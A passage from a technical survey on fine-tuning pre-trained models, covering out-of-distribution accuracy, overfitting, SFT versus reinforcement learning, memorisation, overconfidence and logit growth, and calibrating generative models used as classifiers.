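This account is harder to apply to generative language models, because much of their fine-tuning adds no new head. The model answers in words, using its existing output layer. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that studies of such fine-tuning are not directly comparable with the original experiments, in which a randomly initialised head caused the drop in accuracy.

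*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) nevertheless found a similar pattern in language models. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), ID accuracy kept rising while OOD accuracy fell in the later stages. Subsequent reinforcement learning restored much of the lost OOD accuracy but reversed some of the ID gain. Unlike in the ten-shift experiments, stopping SFT earlier would have avoided part of the drop in OOD accuracy.

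Some of the loss in accuracy can be traced to particular changes in the weights. A weight matrix can be split into directions, called singular vectors, and a strength for each. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), undoing the rotation of the directions changed accuracy far more than undoing the changes in strength. Restoring some of the original directions recovered OOD accuracy in a LLaMA model, while a Qwen model was fairly robust throughout. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) adds that SFT quickly introduces specialised features, while reinforcement learning largely preserves those of the base model. These results support the broad idea that changes to the representation can harm OOD accuracy, but not the specific cause described by the linear model, which starts with an untrained head that was absent here.

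Leaving the weights unchanged can also work better than fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compared giving models the same information in the prompt and through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, though there were exceptions. The comparison does not show that distortion caused the difference.

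A more direct test is to hold the features in place and measure how much OOD accuracy returns. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used small Pythia language models from ten pre-training runs that differed only in random seed. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people and places, the models had to combine two facts learned separately. The ten versions of the larger, 410-million-parameter model ranged in accuracy from 0.30 to 0.54, despite identical fine-tuning. For the weakest version of the 160-million-parameter model, a penalty that kept the features near their starting values raised accuracy from 0.222 to between 0.244 and 0.291. Training the same model to imitate the features of a stronger version (a form of distillation) raised it to 0.403. If distortion were the main problem, the penalty should have recovered most of the loss. In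 this task, the features produced by pre-training mattered more than how well fine-tuning preserved them.

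## When does adaptation overfit, and what is memorised?

A network with billions of weights can memorise a few hundred labelled examples, including their accidental details. A network trained on so few examples from random weights usually does this and fails on new examples. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network on the same examples often works, because its weights are already close to a solution and need to change little.

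### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

Many settings of the weights fit a small training set perfectly, and gradient descent tends to find one near its starting point. If it starts from pre-trained weights, the solution reuses features that already distinguish, say, favourable film reviews from hostile ones, so it is more likely to work on new examples than a solution found from random weights. A short training run with a small learning rate keeps the weights near the pre-trained ones.

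Intrinsic dimension measures how small the adjustment can be. Instead of training all $D$ weights, one trains a list $z$ of only $d$ numbers and sets

$$\theta = \theta_0 + A z,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pre-trained weights and $A$ is a random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns that stays fixed. Every weight can change, but only in the combinations that $A$ allows. One repeats the training with larger and larger $d$. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches a chosen share of full fine-tuning's accuracy, usually 90%.

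In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found that training about 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa, which has over a hundred million weights, to reach 90% of its full fine-tuning score at judging whether one sentence paraphrases another. The smallest count of trained numbers that reaches this threshold is called the intrinsic dimension. It fell with more pre-training and tended to be lower in larger models. The threshold is lenient, because if full fine-tuning scores 90%, the target is 81%, and answering "yes" every time scores about 67% on that dataset.

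### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A short description of the fine-tuned model leads to a guarantee about its errors. Suppose that $b$ bits are enough to write the model down, given $\theta_0$ and $A$. There are then at most $2^b$ possible models. For any single model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its error rate on $n$ random examples is much lower than its true error rate. Adding up these chances over all $2^b$ models gives a compression bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

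$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat L(h)$ is the model's error rate on the training examples and $L(h)$ is its error rate on new ones.

Storing 200 numbers at 8 bits each takes 1,600 bits. With 100,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.07, so a model with 5% training error has at most about 12% error on new examples. With 400 training examples, the square root is 1.18, and the bound guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The adjustment would have to fit into 7 bits to bring the square root down to 0.1. So although the bound explains why the number of weights need not matter, it does not account for fine-tuning that succeeds with a few hundred examples.

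A PAC-Bayes bound uses the distance from the starting point instead of the number of bits. One chooses a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the task data, for example a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ centred on the pre-trained weights. A second Gaussian, $Q$, has the same variance but is centred on the fine-tuned weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\hat L] + \sqrt{\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

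The bound is smaller when the weights move less. A larger $\sigma$ also lowers it, but only if the model still fits the training data with that much noise added to its weights.

Both bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so they guarantee nothing about a second hospital. They also limit only the error rate, not miscalibration. The guarantee fails if the pre-training data included the task's examples, because the starting point was then not independent of them. A large bound does not show that a model has overfitted, because the true error may be far below it.

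### Signs of overfitting

The loss on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a two-class model gets 90 of 100 validation examples right at confidence 0.9 and the other ten wrong at confidence 0.7. Further training then raises every confidence to 0.99 without changing any answers. Accuracy stays at 90%, but the log loss rises from 0.22 to 0.47 because the model has become more confident, which the next section explains.

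Large differences in results between random seeds are another warning sign. The seed determines the starting weights of a new head and the order of the examples. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, hundreds of times on each of four datasets, changing only the seeds, and the results varied considerably. Such variation can mean that there is too little data to determine the solution. But Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow found a year later that the failed runs had not fitted even the training data, because vanishing gradients had stalled optimisation. Smaller learning rates and more passes through the data made the results more stable. It is therefore worth checking the training loss before attributing the variation to overfitting.

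The most direct evidence of overfitting is a fall in accuracy on new data as the number of epochs (passes through the training data) increases. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a base language model, on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After 16 epochs with a gradually falling learning rate, accuracy on most tests had held steady or was still rising. When they doubled the learning rate and kept it constant, accuracy eventually fell on most tests, including maths.

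### Few labelled images and natural shifts

With little data, a remedy for distribution shift that works on a full dataset may fail. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this on three tasks:

- **ImageNet:** 1, 5 or about 13 training images per class, with five shifted test sets.
- **iWildCam:** 1,370 to 25,931 photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, tested on other cameras.
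- **Camelyon:** 3,000 to 30,000 tissue images with or without tumours, tested on another hospital's images.

"Low-shot" here still means at least a thousand images in total. The table gives OOD accuracy for models of the same size. Where there was any training, the figure is an average over the three training sizes. DINO was pre-trained on ImageNet's images without their labels.

| Model | ImageNet shifts | New cameras | New hospital |
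|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4% | 16.8% | 51.6% |
| CLIP, new head | 27.5% | 19.1% | 77.3% |
| DINO, new head | 22.0% | 19.8% | 84.3% |

On the ImageNet shifts, training a new head on the few labelled images halved CLIP's accuracy, so it was better not to use them. On the tumour images, zero-shot CLIP was barely better than guessing, and labelled images were essential. DINO did better than CLIP there despite its much smaller pre-training set.

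Singh and colleagues then tried several remedies, counting one as a success only if it raised both OOD accuracy and effective robustness. LP-FT raised one model's accuracy at the new hospital by 7.5 points with all 302,436 training images, but gave no gain with 15,000. Only WiSE-FT, the weight averaging that Wortsman and colleagues proposed, succeeded on all three tasks at every training-set size, and only with CLIP. Even this result is weaker than it looks, because on the tumour images Singh and colleagues set the mixing weight to 1, which in the method's original definition means using the fine-tuned model without averaging.

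### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a language model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplies. In the kind of reinforcement learning (RL) discussed here, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Chu, Zhai and colleagues argued in 2025 that *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, and their title became a slogan.

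"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on two synthetic tasks whose rules could be changed. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training but had to use left and right in the test. On the text version of the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 81% to 92%, while further SFT reduced it to 1%. The model still needed some SFT before reinforcement learning, because otherwise it did not follow the required answer format.

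Ren and colleagues questioned whether the SFT models in such comparisons had been trained for long enough. They varied the length of training while keeping the data and base model fixed. After one epoch on the maths problems, they saw the familiar result that maths improved a lot while other abilities improved little or got worse. With more training, accuracy on many of the other tests recovered. After eight epochs, it had risen from the base model's 37.5% to 55.1% on programming, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

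They then kept the eight epochs and varied the data. Training on short, human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered programming accuracy to 20.4%. When they trained models of different sizes on the same data, the 14-billion-parameter model gained most, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained little or lost accuracy. They also ran reinforcement learning on the same questions for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. The two methods did not use equal computation, so this does not establish that SFT is better in general.

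Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at the amount of training data. Reinforcement learning generates several answers per question, eight in their case, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually trains on only one in these comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths questions with both methods and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question did worse. SFT came close when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found (about 39,000). It did about as well as reinforcement learning after they added about 98,000 incorrect answers to match the total number of answers.

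With one answer per question, SFT worked better on answers from the model already trained with reinforcement learning than on answers from a stronger model, and best on a mixture of the two. With the full number of answers, a 90%/10% mixture did better than reinforcement learning. On a second base model, the best mixture only tied with reinforcement learning, at 42.6 against 42.5. So SFT can match reinforcement learning here, but largely by copying answers that reinforcement learning made available.

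Some of the measured gap may also come from how the answers were formatted. One SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. This suggests that the scoring program could not parse many of the model's answers. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods, which larger datasets include more often. But they count a method as covered only if it appears at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large will cover more methods almost automatically.

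Neither reply repeats the 2025 experiment. Chu and colleagues changed the rule of a task that the model had learned, while the replies test whether training on maths helps with other subjects. A model can improve at other subjects and still apply an old rule where it no longer holds. The replies undermine the general slogan, but they do not refute the original result for cases where the training answers are short and the rule changes.

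Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, argue that the problem is what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model memorise. Ordinary SFT on maths problems and their solutions lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on new problems from 30.6% to 23.4%. They then drew theorems from the same training set and wrote out when each applies and what its terms refer to. Training on these raised accuracy to 39.4%. A larger Llama model showed the same pattern, but ordinary SFT helped a Mistral model.

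### Repeating a small set of examples

Memorisation is not always harmful. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a few examples many times, which encourages memorisation, can work much better than training on more examples once. They fine-tuned base models on long worked solutions, using 51,200 updates of one example each in every run. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a science test, and each entry comes from a separate training run.

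| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

By 32 epochs, all three models correctly predicted every next word or word fragment in the training solutions. Olmo's validation loss rose substantially with more epochs, but its accuracy did not fall. Qwen3-4B did overfit, losing more than half its peak accuracy by 128 epochs. Ren and colleagues found the same advantage for repetition. With the number and size of updates fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

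Much of the gain seems to come from models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and unfinished answers count as wrong. Going by the table, roughly 70% of Olmo's finished answers were right after one epoch and 44% after 32. The few questions the one-epoch model finished were probably easier, but these figures provide no evidence that repetition made its reasoning more accurate.

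This is consistent with the finding that more data helps, because Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates fixed, so every new example replaced a repetition of an old one. Ren and colleagues kept eight epochs and the same number of updates but used eight times as many examples, in larger batches, and accuracy on the science questions rose further, to 63.3%. New examples are most useful once the model has had enough passes to learn from them.

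### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Memorising a fact often does not help a model with other problems, although memorising a worked solution may. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught language models facts the models did not already know, such as which gene is expressed in an embryo and which drug targets that gene. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required combining two of them, such as which drug targets the gene expressed in that embryo.

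The researchers suspected that the model stored the facts in layers where its reasoning could not use them. To test this, they copied the internal representation of the first item (here, the embryo) from one layer to another while the model answered. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 12% to 50%, while copying a representation from an unrelated fact gave only 19%. The 50% is an upper limit because they used the correct answers to choose the best layers. Asking the model to reason in steps instead gave 39%, so it could already use much of the knowledge if it wrote out the intermediate fact.

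Once a model recites a fact correctly, the training loss and its gradients are close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact to where it would be useful. Dai and colleagues added a second loss that pulls the middle layer's representation towards that of a later layer. This nearly doubled accuracy on the two-fact questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models, without harming recall.

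### When to stop training

The usual advice is to stop training when validation results begin to worsen. This is sensible when accuracy has peaked, and stopping earlier also avoided some of the late OOD losses described in the previous section. But for long reasoning examples, validation loss can rise while accuracy is still improving. Accuracy can also dip before it recovers, as it did for Ren and colleagues, so stopping at the first decline may leave the model at its worst point.

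Kopiczko and colleagues suggest tracking the share of next words in the training solutions that the model predicts correctly, and stopping when it approaches 100%. This rule is approximate: Qwen3-4B did best at 96% and was already worse at 99.9%. It is safer to save the model at several points, continue past the first dip, and compare the saved versions on new examples of the task. If the task requires combining facts, those examples must require it too, because Dai and colleagues' models would have scored almost perfectly on a test of recall.

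## Why do fine-tuned models become overconfident?

Continued training can make a classifier more confident without making it more accurate. This follows from the loss function that most fine-tuning uses, and it happens most easily when the training set is small enough for the model to get every example right.

### How the logits grow

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

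$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, which is the log loss on the training examples.

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the margin $m$, the logit of the correct class minus the other logit. The correct class gets probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. A margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127, while a margin of 4 gives 0.98 and 0.018. Doubling every logit raises a margin of 2 to 4 without changing the predicted class for any example.

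The loss on a correctly classified example never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margin, though more and more slowly. If the margin started at zero and followed only its own gradient, it would take about seven times as long to reach 4 as to reach 2. A short fine-tuning run therefore limits how large the margin gets.

Mistakes work against it. Doubling a margin of −2 raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. Suppose that a model gets a share $a$ of the examples right, that all its margins have the same size $m$, and that we multiply its logits by $s$. The average loss is

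$$a\ln(1+e^{-sm}) + (1-a)\ln(1+e^{sm}),$$

and it is lowest when $1/(1+e^{-sm}) = a$, that is, when confidence equals accuracy. If the model gets 90% of the training examples right, the best confidence is 0.9. If it gets all of them right, the loss keeps falling as $s$ increases, and confidence drifts towards 1. On new examples the same model might be right only 90% of the time. This is how validation loss can rise while accuracy stays the same.

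In this simple case, the model becomes overconfident because it is more accurate on the training examples than on new ones. The lack of a large gap may also explain why base language models are often well calibrated. They are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text, and inflated logits would raise both.

The problem is worse on unfamiliar inputs, because the same head computes their logits. For example, if a model's logits for two classes differ by 1 on a blurred photograph, its confidence is 0.73. If fine-tuning doubles the logits, its confidence rises to 0.88, although the model has learned nothing new about blurred photographs.

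### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

The rise in ECE that Oh and colleagues measured after full fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 fits this account. It was much larger on the five shifted test sets (from 0.074 to 0.219 on average) than on ImageNet. The results for each test set show that the rise does not depend on a loss of accuracy:

| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | Zero-shot ECE | Fine-tuned ECE | LP-FT ECE |
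|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.5% | 0.057 | 0.088 | 0.051 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 71.7% | 0.055 | 0.147 | 0.089 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 77.7% | 70.1% | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.061 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 50.0% | 44.0% | 0.097 | 0.300 | 0.205 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 49.1% | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.166 |
| ObjectNet | 54.2% | 52.6% | 0.078 | 0.275 | 0.212 |

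On ImageNetV2, accuracy rose by almost 10 points, yet the ECE nearly tripled. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell by more than 7 points, and the ECE rose less than on any other shifted set.

ECE alone cannot show whether the fine-tuned model was overconfident throughout. If it was, its average confidence fell from about 90% on ImageNet to 79% on the shifted sets. This 11-point drop was far too small to match the 24-point drop in accuracy.

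If hard labels drive the growth of the logits, softer targets should reduce it. As part of their method, CaRot, Oh and colleagues added a loss that trains the model to match the probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself. This loss reduced the average ECE under distribution shift from 0.219 to 0.170, which is still more than twice the zero-shot figure, so hard labels are probably only part of the cause.

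With LP-FT, the average shifted ECE rose only to 0.147, and accuracy stayed slightly above that of zero-shot CLIP. Even this partial success depended on the model. With two other versions of CLIP, LP-FT was less accurate under shift than zero-shot prediction and had a higher ECE than ordinary fine-tuning:

| CLIP version | Zero-shot shifted ECE | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.096 | 0.280 | 0.327 |
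| ViT-L/14 | 0.071 | 0.204 | 0.252 |

Large weights in the head may be one reason fine-tuned models become overconfident. Tomihari and Sato observed that the head's weights were larger after linear probing. Larger weights reduce feature distortion during fine-tuning, but they also produce larger logits from the same features, which could make the model more overconfident.

A good ECE on ID data can be misleading, as it was for LP-FT with ViT-B/16. Bihani and Rayz point out in *The Reliability Paradox* that fine-tuned language models often rely on shortcuts, cues that predict the label without being relevant to the task, and that a low calibration error can hide this. This problem has nothing to do with the overall size of the logits.

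In the hospital example, suppose that 90% of patients with a chest drain at one hospital have the disease, and a classifier predicts a probability of 0.9 whenever it detects a drain. The classifier is perfectly calibrated for these patients. At a hospital where only half the patients with a drain have the disease, the same prediction is 0.4 too high. Measuring calibration at the first hospital would not have revealed this error.

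### Classes missing from the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can also change the logits of some classes relative to others. Suppose a pre-trained classifier recognises a thousand kinds of object in photographs. Someone wants it to recognise sketches of the same objects but has sketches of only 500 kinds. After fine-tuning on these, the classifier almost never predicts the other 500.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's features even for classes absent from the fine-tuning data, although the model appears to have forgotten those classes. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested the features without using the model's head. For each class, it averaged the features of some held-out images, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. On artistic renditions and sketches of ImageNet objects, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of this method on absent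 classes from 32.5% to 50.5%.

They then split the model's prediction into two steps. If $S$ is the set of classes used in fine-tuning, $U$ the set of absent classes and $c$ a class in $U$, then

$$p(c \mid x) = p(U \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, U).$$

The factor $p(c \mid x, U)$ ranks the absent classes among themselves, and this ranking was no less accurate after fine-tuning. However, $p(U \mid x)$, the probability that the image shows any absent class, fell sharply.

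The gradient of cross-entropy explains the collapse. For an example with label $y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $z_c$ is $p_c - 1$ if $c = y$ and $p_c$ otherwise. An absent class is never the label, so its derivative is always positive, and every update pushes its logit down. Mai and colleagues found that the head's weights for the absent classes all moved in similar directions, so their logits fell together and largely kept their order.

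Suppose a model gives a sketch of a truck logits of 5 for truck, 3 for bus and 7 for dog, and only dog was in the fine-tuning data. The model ranks truck above bus but predicts dog. Adding 3 to the logit of every absent class gives 8 for truck, 6 for bus and 7 for dog, so the model correctly predicts truck.

Mai and colleagues tested this correction, using a single offset $\gamma$ for all absent classes. The table gives accuracy when the model chooses among all the classes. ImageNet-R/S combines the renditions and sketches, VTAB is a collection of image tasks, eight of which are used here, and Office-Home contains everyday objects in four visual styles.

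| Model | ImageNet-R/S: trained | absent | VTAB: trained | absent | Office-Home: trained | absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% | 59.3% | 57.4% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 3.5% | 86.4% | 39.1% | 88.3% | 22.4% |
| With estimated offset | 80.3% | 30.5% | 85.3% | 48.2% | 87.7% | 44.9% |
| With best offset | 73.6% | 47.6% | 75.6% | 62.8% | 79.1% | 66.9% |

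The estimated offset is the average gap, measured on the fine-tuning data alone, between the logits of the absent classes and those of the trained classes other than the correct one. The best offset shows the upper limit of what an offset can achieve, because the researchers chose it using the test data. With it, accuracy on the absent classes exceeded the original model's on all three benchmarks, but remained well below the 70% to 83% that the model reached when fine-tuned on every class. The best offset also reduced accuracy on the trained classes somewhat.

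Choosing the offset without test data is difficult. Mai and colleagues treated some of the fine-tuning classes as if they were absent and chose the offset that balanced accuracy between those classes and the rest. This came close to the best offset on Office-Home, but on VTAB it lowered overall accuracy from 62.8% without correction to 57.4%.

The improvement in the features is compatible with feature distortion, since both follow from the rule that an update for one example mostly changes the features of similar inputs. Here the absent classes appear in the same new style as the trained ones, so learning to handle a sketch of a dog also helps with a sketch of a wolf. The gains were smaller when there were very few fine-tuning classes or when they were all of one kind, such as dogs. They also depended on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent worked over a wide range of settings,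 while adaptive methods such as Adam, which are common choices for fine-tuning, needed small learning rates.

Mai and colleagues call their correction "calibration", although the term usually means matching confidence to accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, can correct general overconfidence, but it never changes which class has the largest logit, so it could not make the model predict the absent classes again. The offset can, but it does not make the model's confidence among the trained classes more accurate.

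### Confidence scores for generated text

Fine-tuning a generative language model changes how its answers rank by confidence, and not always for the worse. Inflated confidence alone would leave that ranking unchanged. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured the change in ranking for six models, from the small BART Base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on translation from English to Afrikaans, question answering and school mathematics. It calculated twelve confidence scores for each model and task, for 216 combinations in total. Some scores use the probabilities of the tokens (the words or word fragments) in the answer. Others measure how much several answers to the same question agree.

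Quality here can be a matter of degree, as in a partly correct translation, so the study used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead of ECE. One discards the outputs in order of confidence, starting with the lowest, and plots the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for a random order and for an ideal order that discards the worst outputs first:

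$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

A PRR of 1 means the score orders the outputs perfectly, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse than chance. The PRR depends only on the order, so the study does not test for the inflation seen in CLIP.

By this measure, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worsened 112 of the 216 combinations, 43 of them significantly, and improved 104, 47 of them significantly. This near-even split is hard to interpret because some of the scores, such as the entropy of the token probabilities, rise when the model is less certain, and the study did not reverse their signs. When BART was fine-tuned for question answering, for example, the PRR of the average token probability rose by 0.626 and that of the token entropy fell by 0.638.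 Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the totals include the second as a deterioration.

The average token probability avoids this problem because a higher value always means more confidence. SFT improved this score's ranking, as measured by PRR, in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were in mathematics, and some were large (0.467 for BART).

The result also depends on the starting point of the comparison. Before SFT, a model may not be attempting the task, so its confidence in its output means little. Compared with the end of the first epoch instead, 110 combinations had worsened by the end of training, but only two significantly. Later epochs can still do harm, since PRR sometimes fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next.

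Other results from the study do resemble logit growth. Average token probabilities tended to rise during training whether or not the answers improved. Between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama 3.1-8B became more confident but gave worse answers on 51% of the test questions in question answering, while the reverse happened on only 12%. But in translation with Flan-T5, another small model, confidence fell while quality rose for 80% of the sentences. Scores based on agreement between answers also tended towards underconfidence.

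One reason the ranking changes is that confidence partly reflects how familiar an example is. SFT raises the probability of outputs like those in the training data, whether or not they are right. On question answering and mathematics, test examples that were more similar to their closest training example tended to get higher confidence. The association was statistically significant but small, so familiarity explains only a little of the variation in confidence. Still, confidence often changed for reasons unrelated to quality. In some BART and Flan-T5 runs, when a change in confidence made a pair of answers lose its correct order, the pair nearly always included an answer whose confidence had moved the wrong way while its quality stayed the same.

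This affects anyone who uses the scores to decide which answers to show. In another test, on questions about common misconceptions, average token probability became better at separating right from wrong answers in four of the six models and worse in two. For Qwen 2.5-14B, its AUROC fell from 0.687 to 0.553, where chance is 0.5. Post-training a base model into a chat assistant raises separate questions because it includes more than SFT on one task.

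### Why pre-training can still improve calibration

Several studies report that pre-training improves calibration, which may seem to contradict the CLIP results. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying X-rays, tissue samples and wildlife photographs. With every calibration method they used, classifiers fine-tuned from pre-trained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from random weights, on both ID and shifted data.

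The two findings use different baselines. Oh and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with networks trained from scratch. A fine-tuned model can be worse calibrated than its zero-shot version and still be much better calibrated than a network trained from scratch. When zero-shot prediction is close to guessing, as it was for CLIP on tumour images, only the comparison with training from scratch is of much practical use.

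The gap between training and test accuracy may explain the benefit of pre-training. Suppose two networks, one pre-trained and one trained from scratch, classify every training example correctly and have an average confidence of 0.95 on new examples. If the network trained from scratch is right on 75% of the new examples, it is overconfident by 0.20. If the pre-trained network is right on 90%, it is overconfident by only 0.05. Both have inflated logits, but the pre-trained network's better features lead to fewer mistakes, so its accuracy is closer to its confidence.

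This would also explain why the benefit depends on the task. *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models* (Mohta and Raffel, 2021) found that pre-training improves calibration less when the fine-tuning task comes from a different domain than the pre-training data. Features learned from everyday photographs are likely to help less with X-rays than with other photographs. If the pre-trained network in the example were right only 80% of the time, it would be overconfident by 0.15 and would lose most of its advantage.

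However, accuracy alone cannot explain how well calibrated a fine-tuned model is. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) varied the amount of pre-training that image classifiers received before fine-tuning on ImageNet. More pre-training images had little consistent effect on calibration error. Longer pre-training made the classifiers more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Developers therefore cannot assume that the more accurate of two pre-trained models, or the one with more pre-training, will have more reliable confidence after fine-tuning.

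## Can a generative model's probabilities be used for prediction?

A generative model assigns probabilities to text or images, not to the classes of a task. Using one as a classifier requires choosing how to derive class probabilities from it, and this choice affects both accuracy and calibration.

### Four routes to a class prediction

Option scoring reads the probability of each possible answer from a language model's output. Let $c(x)$ be a prompt containing the input $x$, and let $v_y$ be the word or letter that stands for class $y$. Then

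$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{P(v_y \mid c(x))}{\sum_k P(v_k \mid c(x))}.$$

Dividing each answer's probability by the total for all the candidate answers discards the probability of every other continuation. If "yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.04, the classifier outputs 0.6 and 0.4, even though the model had a 0.9 probability of writing something else. When an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage.

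A second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "high" or "very low". A variant called P(True) is to ask the model whether a given answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to the word "true" as the confidence.

One can also train a head on the model's hidden states, as in linear probing, but this requires labelled examples. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai et al., 2023) did this with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and compared the result with a fourth method that needs no training.

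That fourth route applies Bayes' rule. If a model can generate inputs for a given class, it can also estimate how probable an input is under each class, and

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y)\,p(x \mid y)}{\sum_k p(k)\,p(x \mid k)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the frequency of the class. A classifier of this kind is called generative, and one that estimates $p(y \mid x)$ directly is called discriminative. With a language model, the difference can be as small as the order of the text. Reading a label after a review gives $p(y \mid x)$, while scoring the review after the words "a positive review" gives $p(x \mid y)$.

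### Bias from wording and label frequency

Option scores depend on details of the prompt that are unrelated to the input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews in a prompt and had GPT-3, an early large language model, classify other reviews as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the four examples could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

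They traced this instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, and favoured labels near the end of the prompt even more. When three positive examples were followed by one negative example, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative. It also favoured words that are common in ordinary text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

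These biases mostly shift the scores of all inputs in the same direction. For one prompt that made GPT-3 answer "positive" too often, raising the threshold for that answer from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%. Finding that threshold takes labelled data, which people who rely on prompting often lack.

Contextual calibration estimates the shift without labels. One replaces the input with a string that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the label probabilities $p_{\text{cf}}$. For real inputs, one divides by them and rescales:

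$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)/p_{\text{cf}}(y)}{\sum_k p(k \mid x)/p_{\text{cf}}(k)}.$$

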